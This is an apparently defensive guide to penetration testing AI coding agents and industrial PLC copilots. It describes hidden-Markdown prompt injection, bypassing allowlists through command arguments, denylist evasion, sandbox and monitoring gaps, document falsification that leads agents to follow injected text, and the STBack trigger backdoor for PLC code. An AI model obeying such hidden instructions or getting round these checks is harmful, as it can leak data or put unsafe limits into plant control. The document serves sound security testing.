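In May 2026 Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research published two penetration tests from 2025, one of a proprietary assistant for GitHub and the other of a proprietary platform for building agents. Earlier research had mostly looked at open-source agents, and these tests give little reason to think that companies with stricter coding standards and formal reviews do better. Both products let the agent run arbitrary code with excessive privileges, read and write files without restriction and open connections to the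 internet. The GitHub assistant also read text written by strangers, which gave it all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

### A bug report for a bug that did not exist

GitHub is a website where developers keep code in repositories. Each repository normally has a list of issues, where people report bugs or request features, and almost anyone with an account can add an issue to a public project. The assistant handled issues in two phases, presumably one to work out a fix and one to make it.

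The testers considered two kinds of attacker. The first is a contributor, who can write an issue but doesn't control the repository, and whose victim is the repository's owner. The second is an owner, who has little reason to attack their own repository and is more likely to target the company that runs the assistant or its other customers. Developers can easily overlook this second attacker, who looks like any other paying customer.

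IBM's testers worked on an isolated copy of the product. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends this for testing any agent, because real exploits against a live one can trigger tool calls, corrupt its memory or expose sensitive data. AWS also recommends dedicated credentials. The testers evidently had considerable access to the products' internals, since they report what the products logged and which privileges the agents had.

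The testers wrote false error reports to mislead the assistant. Real reports often include steps for reproducing the fault, which a developer who wants to fix it will run, and an assistant built to fix bugs has good reason to do the same. A filter that blocked every issue containing instructions would therefore block many of the most useful ones, much as a stricter classifier in Copilot would have blocked ordinary office mail.

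A person might still have noticed something odd in the issue before the assistant acted on it, so the testers hid instructions in parts of the issue's Markdown that the finished page doesn't display, such as comments. Because the model receives the Markdown source, an owner could read the whole page, find a sensible bug report and unknowingly pass the hidden instructions to the assistant.

This is the white-text PDF attack in another format, and ordinary code can partly defend against it. The product could remove everything the page doesn't display, or show the reviewer exactly what the model will read. Neither measure would stop a false report written in visible text.

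The assistant also had an allowlist, a list of permitted command patterns. The allowlist failed because a command can match a permitted pattern and still do harm.

Weak isolation did the most to make the attack serious. The agent's commands could reach the system's stored copies of repositories, so an attacker could access them with a single injected issue. If the commands had reached only the repository where the attacker filed the issue, and that repository was public, the attacker could have read little that wasn't already visible on GitHub. Changing the code would still be a real harm. Testers should therefore rate such an injection by what the code can reach from where it runs, which they can determine without a successful injection.

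### A debug interface and leftover data

Customers of the second product built their own agents, which makes the scope of a test harder to settle. A customer who writes an agent's instructions can make it produce almost anything, and the product is usually meant to allow this. It becomes a security problem when the agent reaches another customer's data or the provider's own systems, so the client and testers need to agree in advance where those boundaries lie.

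One of the platform's flaws needed no prompt injection. A debug interface, which developers use to try out code as they build software, ran code without going through the model, so the model's training and instructions could not block any of it. As with the numbered chatbots that usd HeroLab tested, a tester who only typed into the chat box would probably have missed this flaw.

Developers can fix such an interface by conventional means, either removing it from the live product or, if customers need it, checking who is calling and running the code in the same restricted environment as all other code.

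The platform also ran code in containers, which are environments with their own files and a limited view of the machine. Software can create a container for a task and delete it afterwards, and developers often rely on this deletion to keep tasks separate. On this platform, some data persisted from one container to another.

A later user's code may read data that an earlier user left behind, or an attacker may leave a file that changes how a later task runs. To check for this, a tester can write a made-up marker everywhere the code is allowed to write, end the session, and look for the marker from a second account. Repeating the check from the same account is also worthwhile, because an injection in one task should not affect a later one.

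### Approval as consent

The IBM team traced these failures to three assumptions that developers had made. One was that a user who approves an action has consented to it. The hidden Markdown is good evidence against this, because even a careful reviewer could not have consented to text that wasn't on the screen.

Approval also fails when the danger is visible. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether users would catch a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only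 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

The agents refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

A classifier that automatically reviews each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The people caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943 and let 110 through.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The study's obvious weakness is that participants worked in a test environment, where a disaster would not have affected them, and people may take more care with their own code. But the participants also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. It seems unlikely that either effect changed the 13.6% figure enough to make the true rate reliable.

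People do pay attention to some questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of the plan rejections must be about quality, since a harmless plan can still be a bad idea. Even so, a product that asks about a few decisions the user understands will probably get better answers than one that asks about every command.

The simplest way to test human approval is to compare what the screen shows with what the software then does, character by character, including any text that runs off the edge. Testers should also find out how much one approval covers. Among Claude Code users, 62% had either turned off approval requests or told the product not to ask again about shell commands (the typed commands that control a computer). After that, an attack may run without anyone being asked to approve it. Testers can also use the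 product normally for an hour and count the requests. If there are 80, the report should not describe human approval as an effective control.

### Matching commands against a list

Another assumption was that matching patterns in a command's text is enough to tell whether the command is safe, but the harm depends on what the command does.

Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) reports the same weakness in three other agent products, which the security firm could not name. Those products ran some commands automatically and asked a person to approve the rest. The testers bypassed the approval step by exploiting the pre-approved commands through their arguments, the words after a program's name that tell it what to do. For example, a program for finding files may have an option that runs another program on every file it finds, so a developer who approves it for searching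 also allows it to run other programs.

The alternative is a denylist, which lists the commands an agent must not run and permits everything else. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, collected 1,709 real denylists from GitHub, containing 13,332 rules. They worked out what each list was meant to prevent, such as printing a file that contains passwords. A language model then proposed other commands with the same effect, and their software ran each one in a sandbox to see whether it worked. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed to block something they were meant to block.

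They found two causes. People who write the lists forget less familiar commands, and they deliberately leave out commands with many uses because the agent needs them for legitimate work. The second cause is hard to fix and also affects allowlists. Completing a list would take 217 more commands on average. Even a list built into Claude Code left out a standard text-processing tool that can start a shell. Claude Code sends commands on that list to the automated check rather than forbidding them, so a user's own allow rule could let the missing tool skip the check.

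The study covered only seven kinds of file operation, so it can't show how well denylists stop network connections. But the method would suit a penetration test. The client gives the testers the denylist, and they identify what each rule is meant to prevent. They then try other ways to get the same effect in a disposable environment and compare the files before and after. For an allowlist, they check whether any option lets a permitted program write a file, contact another machine or start another program.

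Users weaken these lists further. As of June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written their own rule for permitting shell commands. Many had permitted an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python, which in effect permits any command. Anthropic now suspends such broad rules while the automated check is on. Other products may not, so a tester should ask to see the settings staff use as well as those the company recommends.

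Lists work better when each entry has a narrow, fixed meaning. If a developer replaces the shell with a function that can only read a named file in the current repository, an attacker has less to reinterpret. But the agent also loses the ability to improvise, which is much of what makes a coding agent useful.

### Monitoring built for other applications

The developers had also assumed that their existing cloud monitoring would detect an attack. The agents ran in environments that had previously hosted ordinary applications and had tools for flagging unusual behaviour. These tools did not flag the testers' malicious activity because it came from trusted internal services rather than an outside address.

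An ordinary web application has a fixed set of functions, so its normal behaviour is fairly easy to describe, whereas an agent writes new code for each task. If an agent reads a hundred files, a monitoring tool can hardly distinguish a search for a bug from theft of the repository. Eykholt and colleagues call the result "a controllable insider threat".

The products also did not always log the model's reasoning, the actions it chose or the results. Conventional logs recorded what the agent did to the surrounding systems, so they could show that a service read some files, but not that it was following instructions in an issue filed by a stranger. Even when the agent's steps were logged, the products rarely stopped an action before it took effect, because checking first would have slowed the agent down.

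To test logging, testers can carry out a few known actions and then ask the client's security team to work out from the logs which text started the task, which commands ran, which files they touched and where any data went. To test monitoring, they should also find out whether anyone noticed the actions at the time. If the test runs on an isolated copy and the staff who watch for intruders monitor only the live system, their failure to notice is not evidence that they would miss a real attack.

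Logs can expose private data, which gives developers a reason to record less. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the IBM team also reviewed, has an incognito mode that skips the normal transcript. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* that the agent can still write files and contact outside services in this mode, but the remaining audit record has no content. An investigator might learn that a tool ran but not what made it run.

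### Four controls and the failures they address

Eykholt and colleagues recommend four controls for any agent. Each addresses some of what went wrong in 2025:

| Control | What it involves | Failures it addresses | A direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | Accounts with few privileges, separate containers, outgoing connections only to approved addresses | Access to stored repositories; data left between containers; harm from the debug interface | Run harmless code that looks for a marker outside its own files |
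| Fine-grained access control | Deciding each tool call by user, repository owner, sensitivity of the data and current task | An issue in one repository opening others; a list that looks only at a command's wording | Start a task in one repository and request a file from another |
| Cleaning of inputs and outputs | Detecting hidden instructions; checking tool requests before they run | Hidden Markdown; some false reports; harmful commands | Compare what the reviewer sees with what the model receives |
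| Logging and monitoring | Recording reasoning, actions and results | Attacks that nobody notices or can explain afterwards | Ask staff to reconstruct a known action |

The third control is the least dependable of the four. Code can strip invisible text, but a false bug report in plain English contains nothing that obviously needs removing. The IBM team also wants products to detect injection patterns, but David C's objection to phrase filters applies to that too.

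Eykholt and colleagues want access control that goes further than usd HeroLab's golden rule. If an agent inherits its owner's right to read ten private repositories, an issue filed in one can expose the other nine. If access also depended on the current task, the agent could read only the repository it was working on. The researchers want the operating system to enforce such limits too, so that they hold even when the agent runs malicious commands.

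Sandboxing would have limited the damage most in these tests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Sandboxing also can't help much when the harmful action is part of the agent's job, as it may be for an assistant that changes settings in a plant.

The word "sandboxed" on a product's data sheet tells a tester little. OpenClaw's documentation is unusually frank about what its sandbox leaves out, and it suggests a series of checks for other products as well:

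1. **Is it on?** OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default. One setting applies it to every session except the agent's main one, which is where the owner usually works. Testers should run a harmless command in each kind of session and see which machine it runs on.

2. **What stays outside?** Only the tools move into the sandbox. The gateway, the central program that receives messages and passes them to the model, stays on the host computer, and so does any tool with "elevated" permission. A flaw in the gateway therefore bypasses the sandbox altogether.

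3. **Which folders are shared?** An owner can connect folders on the host to the sandbox, sometimes with permission to write. OpenClaw blocks several dangerous choices by default, including common places for storing keys. The testers can put a marker in a folder just outside the shared ones and try to read it.

4. **Can it reach the network?** Once someone turns the sandbox on, its standard containers have no network access by default. That would stop stolen data from leaving directly, but it also stops the agent from installing software, so owners have a reason to change it. The testers should try to contact their own server, and also internal machines that an outsider couldn't reach.

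5. **Who shares it?** OpenClaw's *Configuration* warns that the "shared" setting gives no isolation between sessions. By default, each agent has one container, so two people who talk to the same agent may still meet each other's files. A marker planted in one session and sought in another will settle the question.

A sandbox can have flaws of its own. The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* describes four vulnerabilities inside OpenClaw's sandbox. NemoClaw, Nvidia's hardened version, would have had them too, because its extra protection works at a different level. The OpenClaw project has since patched them, but many users were still running older versions. A test report should therefore record the versions of both the sandbox and the model.

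### OpenClaw and the power to act as the user

In February 2026 the IBM team reviewed OpenClaw's code and design to see whether agents had improved. OpenClaw is open source, but the team considers it representative because companies often copy or build on popular open-source agents. Its owner sends it requests through apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and it can run shell commands, work in a browser and edit files on the owner's computer.

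OpenClaw had many defences by then. Owners could list who was allowed to talk to the agent and which tools it could use, and a scanner checked shared add-ons, called "skills". The project also listed formal verification (mathematical proof that software has certain properties), but the IBM team could not assess it because the repository with the details had been removed.

There were separate lists of rules for the whole installation, each agent, each session and each tool, and it was complicated to work out which rules took precedence. An owner could therefore easily write a valid policy that didn't do what they wanted. An automatic audit would find nothing wrong with it, because the audit can't compare the policy with what the owner intended.

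The team claims that fixing bugs cannot remove all of OpenClaw's risk. The agent usually ran with its owner's privileges, its main session was outside the sandbox by default, and it could change its own code and settings. In theory, an indirect injection could make it switch off its own security features. If the owner had also allowed administrator commands without a password, the agent could install updates, but an attacker who hijacked it could change passwords and keep control of the machine. The team calls this risk "an intrinsic byproduct of the agent's power to act as the user" and distinguishes it from ordinary bugs, such as a one-click takeover that another researcher had found and a container flaw that could make the service unavailable.

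MITRE (2026) investigated attacks on OpenClaw in the same month and had similar findings. It listed changes to an agent's configuration among the common techniques, along with prompt injection and misuse of the agent's tools. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* argues that these risks apply to agents in general and that OpenClaw adds no new category. Trend Micro sells security products, but its argument is hard to fault, since every agent that does useful work for someone needs some of that person's powers.

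Part of the risk was repairable. OpenClaw had used a denylist to stop agents from changing dangerous settings, but the list missed some. According to OSV (2026), a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, version 2026.4.23 replaced it with an allowlist. An agent can now change only a few settings through the gateway, such as those for its prompt and model, and the gateway rejects other changes. This list is more likely to work than a list of shell commands, because changing a setting has a much narrower effect than running a program.

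However, the repair closes only the official route. An agent running outside the sandbox with its owner's file permissions could presumably edit the settings file directly. The IBM team's claim therefore holds for an agent with all its owner's powers and gets weaker as the owner takes powers away. Taking powers away also makes the agent less useful, so the owner has to decide how far to restrict it.

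NCC Group, a security testing firm, suggests one such trade-off. To find urgent emails, the main agent would pass each message to a second agent that has no tools and can answer only true or false, and ordinary code would check that the answer is one of the two. The worst an attacker could do is get an email wrongly marked as urgent. This works because a true or false answer is enough for the task. The GitHub assistant could not handle its issues this way, since it has to know what the bug report describes to fix the bug.

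The maintainers reject much of the criticism. OpenClaw's security policy describes running commands on the owner's computer without asking as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". Owners can turn on approvals to help keep the agent to what they intended, but people who need strong boundaries should use sandboxing and separate machines. In a post about the project's first months, OpenClaw's founder writes that OpenClaw is built for one trusted person per agent. Anyone else who talks to the agent shares its access to tools, which the founder calls "the design, not a hidden auth bug".

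The founder's example of unfair testing is *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper in which 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. The researchers had given the agents administrator rights and turned off guardrails, a setup ordinary users don't get by default. The founder also objects that they used no sandbox, but the sandbox is off by default, so most new users wouldn't have had one either.

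Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, outsiders filed 1,309 security reports about OpenClaw. The maintainers published 535 of them as real flaws, an average of almost five a day, and closed 746 as invalid, including many that amounted to "the agent runs commands". Of 109 reports labelled critical, they published 14. These figures come from the maintainers, who judged the reports themselves. A finding against an agent should name the boundary that the attack crossed, such as the one between a stranger and the owner, because running commands may be what the product is for.

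OpenClaw was designed for one trusted person, but version 2.0, released in August, lets several people work in one session, and the owner decides who may read, suggest or take part. Pogorelec reports that the developers warn these controls are not a security boundary, but colleagues will probably treat them as one. A company that tests such a set-up should assume that the least trusted person in the session can do whatever the agent can.

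### Whether newer agents do better

One IBM team tested only two products and chose both what to look for and what to publish, so the tests can't show how many commercial agents have a debug interface like this one or keep repositories within an attacker's reach. They are stronger evidence against the first two assumptions, because one good counterexample is enough to show that a click or a list of patterns can't be trusted on its own. The case against cloud monitoring depends more on the particular company, since another might have configured its alarms better.

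Models have also changed a lot since 2025. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test newer ones with 72 indirect injections, each tried ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with the automated check on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in its coding agent Codex with a comparable check, 5.83% of attempts succeeded. The attackers developed their injections against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the models under test, which a determined attacker would do. When Apollo Research, another safety firm, built attacks to find the check's weak points, the check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

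The AI Now Institute also succeeded against newer models in 2026. It attacked Claude Code and Codex while they were checking other people's code for vulnerabilities. A user only had to ask the agent to assess an open-source library, and text planted in the library then led the agent to run the attacker's code. The models included Sonnet 5, which had resisted all of Trajectory Labs' attempts.

The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs reused a fixed set of attacks, while the AI Now Institute built an attack specifically for agents that assess other people's code. A company whose agent works mainly in other people's repositories should give more weight to the second result. It should also check what the agent's account can access, since one bad issue was enough to open the stored repositories in IBM's first test.

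## Industrial assistants that write documents and controller code

An industrial copilot is an assistant built on a language model that helps engineers write code for factory automation. This code runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives machinery. A coding agent's output often runs on an ordinary computer within seconds, but PLC code may take weeks to reach the controller, and people can check it several times on the way. An attacker who steers an industrial copilot usually can't open a valve directly, but may be able to put a wrong number into a file that an engineer later loads into the controller.

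### What the copilots do for engineers

Siemens launched its Eigen Engineering Agent in April 2026, after a pilot with more than 100 companies. The agent works with TIA Portal, the software in which engineers program Siemens controllers. According to Siemens, it writes PLC code, builds operator screens and configures devices. Engineers can also upload a spreadsheet of devices for the agent to set up, according to Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work*. In June, Siemens announced that the agent could also read electrical design files (Motion and Mechatronics, *Siemens Takes AI for the Physical World to the Next Level*, 2026). Another Siemens copilot discusses faults with maintenance staff and suggests changes (Siemens).

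On 25 November, Siemens announced a version for PCS 7, its control system for chemical, pharmaceutical and oil and gas plants. Engineering such a plant starts with spreadsheets that describe thousands of sensors, valves and pumps, each with its own alarm limits. Engineers currently copy most of this data into the control system by hand, which can take months. The agent picks a template for each device and fills in the limits and units.

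For a tester, these spreadsheets and design files are entry points, since suppliers and contractors probably write some of them. Whatever the copilot makes of them normally reaches the machinery in four steps:

1. **Draft.** The copilot produces code, a table of settings or a document.
2. **Review.** An engineer accepts, edits or rejects it.
3. **Simulation.** The engineer runs the program against a software model of the machine.
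4. **Download.** The engineer transfers the program to the PLC. (Engineers call this a download because they think of it from the controller's end.)

Some workflows deploy code without simulating it first. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes a prototype copilot from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. It can answer questions, write code, have the code compiled (translated into a form the controller can run) and deploy it to a Mitsubishi PLC. An engineer must trigger each step after the first. In the published demonstration, on a small plant that sorts coloured discs, the engineer went straight from a successful compilation to deployment. A mistake there could do little harm, but a chemical plant would need a simulation before deployment. Kersting and Benndorf have not yet evaluated the prototype quantitatively, and they note that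 commercial copilots also lack controlled evaluations.

Siemens keeps its PCS 7 agent separate from the running plant, and engineers decide which changes go into production, so a hijacked agent can't alter the plant by itself. The agent also checks its results before engineers apply a change, partly by comparing them with the engineering data it started from. If that data contains an incorrect alarm limit, the comparison will only confirm that the agent copied the limit accurately.

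### False facts in the Purdue experiment

A false limit can do harm without anyone stealing a password or opening a confidential file. In November 2026, three researchers at Purdue University measured how easily an attacker could get such errors into industrial documents. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, gave five models six tasks:

- turn a data sheet into a standard digital product description
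- summarise the hazards in a chemical's safety data sheet
- write maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes
- extract prices and other terms from suppliers' offers
- write quality-control reports from inspectors' notes
- classify goods for customs from shipping manifests.

The researchers created five source documents for each task and specified the output format. They then hid a malicious instruction at a random place in the document or added it to the end of the prompt. A dishonest supplier could hide an instruction in a document. Adding one to the prompt requires more access, since the attacker has to change the request on its way to the model, perhaps by tampering with the software that assembles it.

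The instructions had five goals:

| Goal | What the injected text tried to do | Success rate, lowest to highest task | Success rate against Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Replace part of the original task | 36–58% | 0% |
| Suppress | Leave out information that belongs in the output | 27–78% | 5% |
| Falsify | Replace a true fact with a false one | 74–97% | 45% |
| Break the format | Make the output depart from the required structure | 61–71% | 1% |
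| Exfiltrate | Reveal information that should stay out of the output | 61–71% | 2% |

In total, 1,953 of 3,000 attacks succeeded (65.1%). The success rate depended most on the model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet followed 10.7% of the injections and OpenAI's GPT-4o followed 55.8%, while three small open models followed between 83.8% and 89.7%. Success rates varied much less by task, from 59.0% for customs to 70.4% for product descriptions and quality control.

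Instructions in the prompt succeeded 73.2% of the time, compared with 57.0% for those in the document. Watson and colleagues suggest that models may give more weight to text near the end of their input, but they did not test this separately. The 57.0% figure is more relevant to a company worried about its suppliers' documents.

### Why falsification worked best

An override has to tell the model to abandon its task, an instruction that models have learned to resist. A falsification can look like an ordinary correction because, as Watson and colleagues point out, users often tell a model that a figure is wrong and needs changing. GPT-4o resisted 70% of the overrides but none of the falsifications.

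A dishonest supplier could more simply print the false number in the data sheet. The model would copy it, as it should, and no defence against prompt injection would help because the document contains no injected instruction. For this reason, Watson and colleagues recommend comparing important facts across several sources. A careful clerk would make the same mistake, although one who had handled similar equipment for years might notice that the number looked odd.

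Checking the format is easier. Ordinary software can reject any output with a missing or extra field, whatever the model was told. Watson and colleagues gave the models a format that forbade extra fields, and think this rule may have made attacks on the format less successful. They did not run the attacks without the rule, so the size of any effect is unknown. A false limit with the right units would still pass a format check.

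### How far to trust the numbers

The researchers counted successes by searching each output for text that showed the attack had worked. This is quick and consistent, but it can misjudge an output that quotes the attack. In one case, Claude warned the reader about a suspicious section in a supplier's offer, but the warning included the confidential reference number that the attacker wanted. Counting that as a leak seems right. In another, Claude kept the real price of $11,040 and warned about hidden text meant to change it to $0.01. A simple search for the false price would count this as a successful attack.

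The researchers also did not check whether the models answered correctly without an attack. A small model that often leaves things out could therefore appear to have obeyed an instruction to suppress information.

All the source documents were synthetic, although the researchers reviewed and edited them to make them realistic. Real data sheets are often longer and messier, which might hide an injection better or make the model less likely to act on it.

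The overall rate is probably too high for current products, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the three open models have only seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. But some plants want a model they can run on their own machines. Kersting and Benndorf's earlier assistant, for example, was designed to keep proprietary code away from cloud providers. A company that chose a small model for this reason should take the high rates seriously.

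One of the paper's two inconsistencies is in its number of trials. It describes two places for the injection, five goals, three wordings for each goal, five models, six tasks and five documents per task, which would give 4,500 trials, not 3,000. Two wordings would give exactly 3,000. The results also fit that total. With 600 trials per model, the five reported rates correspond to 538, 513, 503, 335 and 64 successes, which add up to 1,953. The headline figure is therefore probably right, and the error is more likely in the description of the wordings.

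The other inconsistency is harder to resolve. The list of models includes "Claude 4.6 Sonnet", but the results refer to "Claude Sonnet 5", which is a different model. The same list wrongly gives Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, as the developer of Alibaba's Qwen, so the mistake may be in the list. Until the researchers correct the inconsistency, a buyer can't tell which version of Claude had the lowest rate.

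### STBack: malicious code on a trigger

A false data sheet affects the projects that use it, but an attacker who can tamper with a copilot's training may affect many more. The attacker can also choose when the copilot misbehaves by planting a backdoor. The model then behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance.

*Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots* (An, Xiaoxia et al., 2026) describes such an attack for PLC code, called STBack. The paper appeared in July in the Findings of the ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The researchers fine-tuned models on pairs of requests and programs. In the poisoned pairs, the request contained the trigger and the program contained one of six kinds of malicious logic designed for PLCs, so the models learned to connect the two. The researchers also used a three-stage automated process to make the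 malicious code less noticeable.

The trigger is part of the request's ordinary meaning, not a strange string of characters. A hypothetical example is a request for a conveyor that starts "gently, to protect fragile goods". An engineer could type this without knowing it was a trigger, so the attacker would not need access to the finished product.

Across several models, the attack succeeded 82.92% of the time on average. The malicious programs were more than 95% similar in meaning to harmless ones and passed the researchers' quality checks. A single changed limit, or a "greater than" that should be "less than", can make a PLC program dangerous, so close similarity to a harmless program does not show that it is safe.

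An and colleagues mention Siemens' copilots as examples of products that such attacks might threaten, but they poisoned models they had fine-tuned themselves. A real attacker would have to get poisoned examples into a supplier's training data or persuade a company to install a poisoned model. The experiment doesn't show how difficult this would be at a large supplier. A company that fine-tunes an open model on PLC code collected from the internet is probably an easier target.

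### Why a product test would probably miss the trigger

Testers write their own prompt injections and know what to look for, but they have to guess a backdoor's trigger because the attacker chose it. If one ordinary request in 10,000 contains the trigger, testers who send 500 different requests have about a 5% chance of including it at all, and they would still have to recognise the malicious code. An attacker could make testers less likely to include the trigger by choosing wording that only one industry uses.

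White-box access helps less than usual because, although testers can search source code for a suspicious condition, they can't find a trigger by inspecting a model's billions of parameters.

Automated defences do not yet fill this gap. Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *ConfGuard* that most were built for classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels, and work poorly on models that can write almost anything. An and colleagues found existing defences ineffective against STBack. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* reports that none of the four defences tested against ProAttack, another poisoning attack, worked on every dataset, and that some made the model less accurate on clean data.

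A penetration test report should therefore not list "no backdoor found" as a result unless it also states how little the testers could have found. They can learn more by asking the supplier:

- Which model is the product based on, and who fine-tuned it?
- Where did the training examples come from, and who could add or change them?
- Does the supplier use customers' projects for training? If so, a malicious customer might be able to poison the model for the others.
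- Can the supplier show that the installed model is the one it tested, for instance with a cryptographic signature?
- Will it tell customers before it changes the model?

Good answers make poisoning harder but can't rule it out. A signature, for example, proves that nobody changed the model after the supplier signed it, but a model poisoned during training would still have a valid signature. So the plant also needs to check each program the copilot writes. It can do this without knowing the trigger, because it examines the resulting code.

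### Checking the code itself

Code analysis examines a program without running it. A simple tool could list every output the program controls, every fixed number in it and every condition that depends on a date or a count. The engineer could then look for anything they can't trace to the request, such as a condition that changes how a conveyor behaves after its thousandth cycle.

The analysis has to take the particular plant into account. *Real Package, Wrong Controller* (Rashid, Hira and Rath, 2026) examined 883 scripts that language models had written to communicate with PLCs. Of these, 14.2% used a library that, according to its documentation, doesn't support the intended controller's manufacturer. Almost all the libraries and functions existed, so a tool that looked only for invented names would have missed most of these errors. The scripts were Python programs from research on attacking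 PLCs, not code for the controllers themselves, so the 14.2% doesn't show how often industrial copilots make this mistake. The same kind of check could still be useful for their code.

Code that compiles can still behave incorrectly. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, tested eight models on 301 programming tasks, using four ways of generating the code. Of 9,632 attempts, 83.99% produced a program that compiled, but only 72.07% produced one that behaved correctly. These failures occurred without any attack on the models. When the models wrote code directly from the requirements, they passed 87% of the tasks whose reference solution had at most 20 lines, but only 49% of those with more than 80.

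A PLC repeats a cycle called a scan, in which it reads its inputs, runs the program and sets its outputs. Chen and colleagues got these figures by running each generated program alongside a correct one and comparing the outputs after every scan.

In one of their examples, GPT-4o wrote a program for a shift register, a row of stored values that should each move one place along when a new value comes in. The program copied the values in the wrong order, so the new value overwrote the whole row. The outputs were wrong for two scans, until a reset corrected them. The program still compiled, ran without errors and finished with the right outputs. On a real machine, two wrong scans might have no effect or might fire a piston at the wrong moment.

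A simulation that checks only some scans can therefore miss faults. Among 157 programs that misbehaved, checking every fifth scan missed 34 (21.66%), and checking only the last scan missed 98. Even checking every scan covers only the situations the testers chose. Half of the tasks had 15 scans or fewer, which would be too few to expose malicious logic that waits until the thousandth scan.

Formal verification can cover such cases. It checks mathematically that a stated property, such as "the pump never runs while the outlet valve is closed", holds in every state the program can reach. Kersting and Benndorf cite an earlier system, LLM4PLC, in which feedback from a compiler, a grammar checker and formal verification raised the success rate of generated code from 47% to 72%. But someone has to state the right property. If the property contains the wrong pressure limit, the software may prove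 that the program enforces that limit.

Tests have the same weakness when the copilot writes them. Chen and colleagues had each model write tests before it wrote any code. The model then wrote five programs and got one chance to repair each one that didn't compile, and the tests helped to choose among the results. The whole method raised the share of correct programs from 74.63% to 83.31%, but these figures don't show how much of the gain came from the tests. A model that misunderstands a requirement may make the same mistake in the code and the test. Siemens sells a copilot for TIA Portal that generates both code and tests. For anything that protects people or equipment, an engineer should write at least some of the tests, using a source that the copilot did not supply.

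### Following a false limit from data sheet to controller

Suppose a company is adding a pressure vessel that can withstand 6 bar to its plant. The company's rule is to sound an alarm at 80% of the maximum pressure and stop the pump at 90%, which gives limits of 4.8 and 5.4 bar. If a data sheet wrongly lists the maximum as 9 bar, the limits become 7.2 and 8.1 bar, and the pump could raise the pressure well above 6 bar.

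The testers work on a copy of the engineering project with no connection to the plant. They prepare three versions of the supplier's data sheet:

- **Clean:** it gives the true maximum of 6 bar.
- **Misprinted:** it gives 9 bar and contains no instructions.
- **Injected:** it visibly gives 6 bar, but hidden text claims that this is an error and that the copilot should use 9.

They also get the true maximum from a certificate that the manufacturer sends directly to the company, and they use that value in every pass condition that depends on the right answer.

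| Stage | What the testers do | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of the data sheet | Submit all three versions | The software accepts the clean version, stops the misprinted one because it disagrees with the certificate, and reports the hidden text in the injected one |
| Generated settings | Give all three to the copilot | The clean and injected versions both give 4.8 and 5.4 bar; every limit shows which document and page it came from |
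| Generated code | Have the copilot write the pump program from the false settings | A separate program compares each limit in the code with the certificate and rejects 7.2 and 8.1 |
| Human review | Mix the false limits into a normal batch of changes | The engineer rejects them and accepts the correct limits |
| Simulation | Raise the simulated pressure slowly from 4 to 9 bar | The pump stops in the first scan that reads 5.4 bar or more; the program with the false limits fails this test |
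| Download | Try to load a rejected program, and an approved one that someone has since altered, into a spare PLC | The engineering software refuses both |

If an early stage stops the false number, the testers should let it through anyway so they can test the later stages, which may have to catch a different error. They should also try the injected version several times.

Comparing the copilot's output from the misprinted and injected sheets shows what needs fixing. If it produces 8.1 bar only from the misprinted sheet, it is working correctly, and the company needs a better way to check its suppliers' figures. If it also produces 8.1 bar from the injected sheet, it has followed hidden instructions, and the developers should remove hidden text before passing the sheet to the model.

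The review has to resemble normal work. Most people in Anthropic's approval study let a clearly dangerous command through, and 8.1 bar doesn't look dangerous to someone who hasn't seen the certificate. When engineers upload a new version of a list, Siemens' PCS 7 agent proposes changes only where the data differs. This gives the reviewer less to read, but it makes a false limit look like a routine update from the supplier. The testers should therefore use a batch of the usual size and not tell the reviewers which change is false, although the reviewers' manager has to agree to this beforehand. They could then repeat the review with the certificate's figure next to each limit to see whether this helps.

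The simulation is easy to get wrong. If its expected result comes from the same data sheet, the pump will stop at 8.1 bar, as the false specification requires, and the test will pass. To check for this, the testers can first run the program with the false limits. If the program passes, the simulation isn't testing whether the vessel is safe.

The report should state which stages caught the false number and whether they caught it on every run. A comparison made by ordinary code should catch it every time, but a reviewer who caught it once might miss it when busy. A real vessel should also have a relief valve that opens without any software. The testers shouldn't count the valve as a pass, because it is meant for cases where all the other checks have failed.

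## Assistants connected to plant control systems

Engineers usually review PLC code written by a copilot and test it in simulation before it reaches a machine. Commands from an assistant connected to a running plant can reach equipment without either check. Operators watch and control a plant through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software, which displays tank levels and alarms and lets them start a pump or change a limit. If a language model can use the same functions, hidden text in a web page it reads may be enough to make it start a pump.

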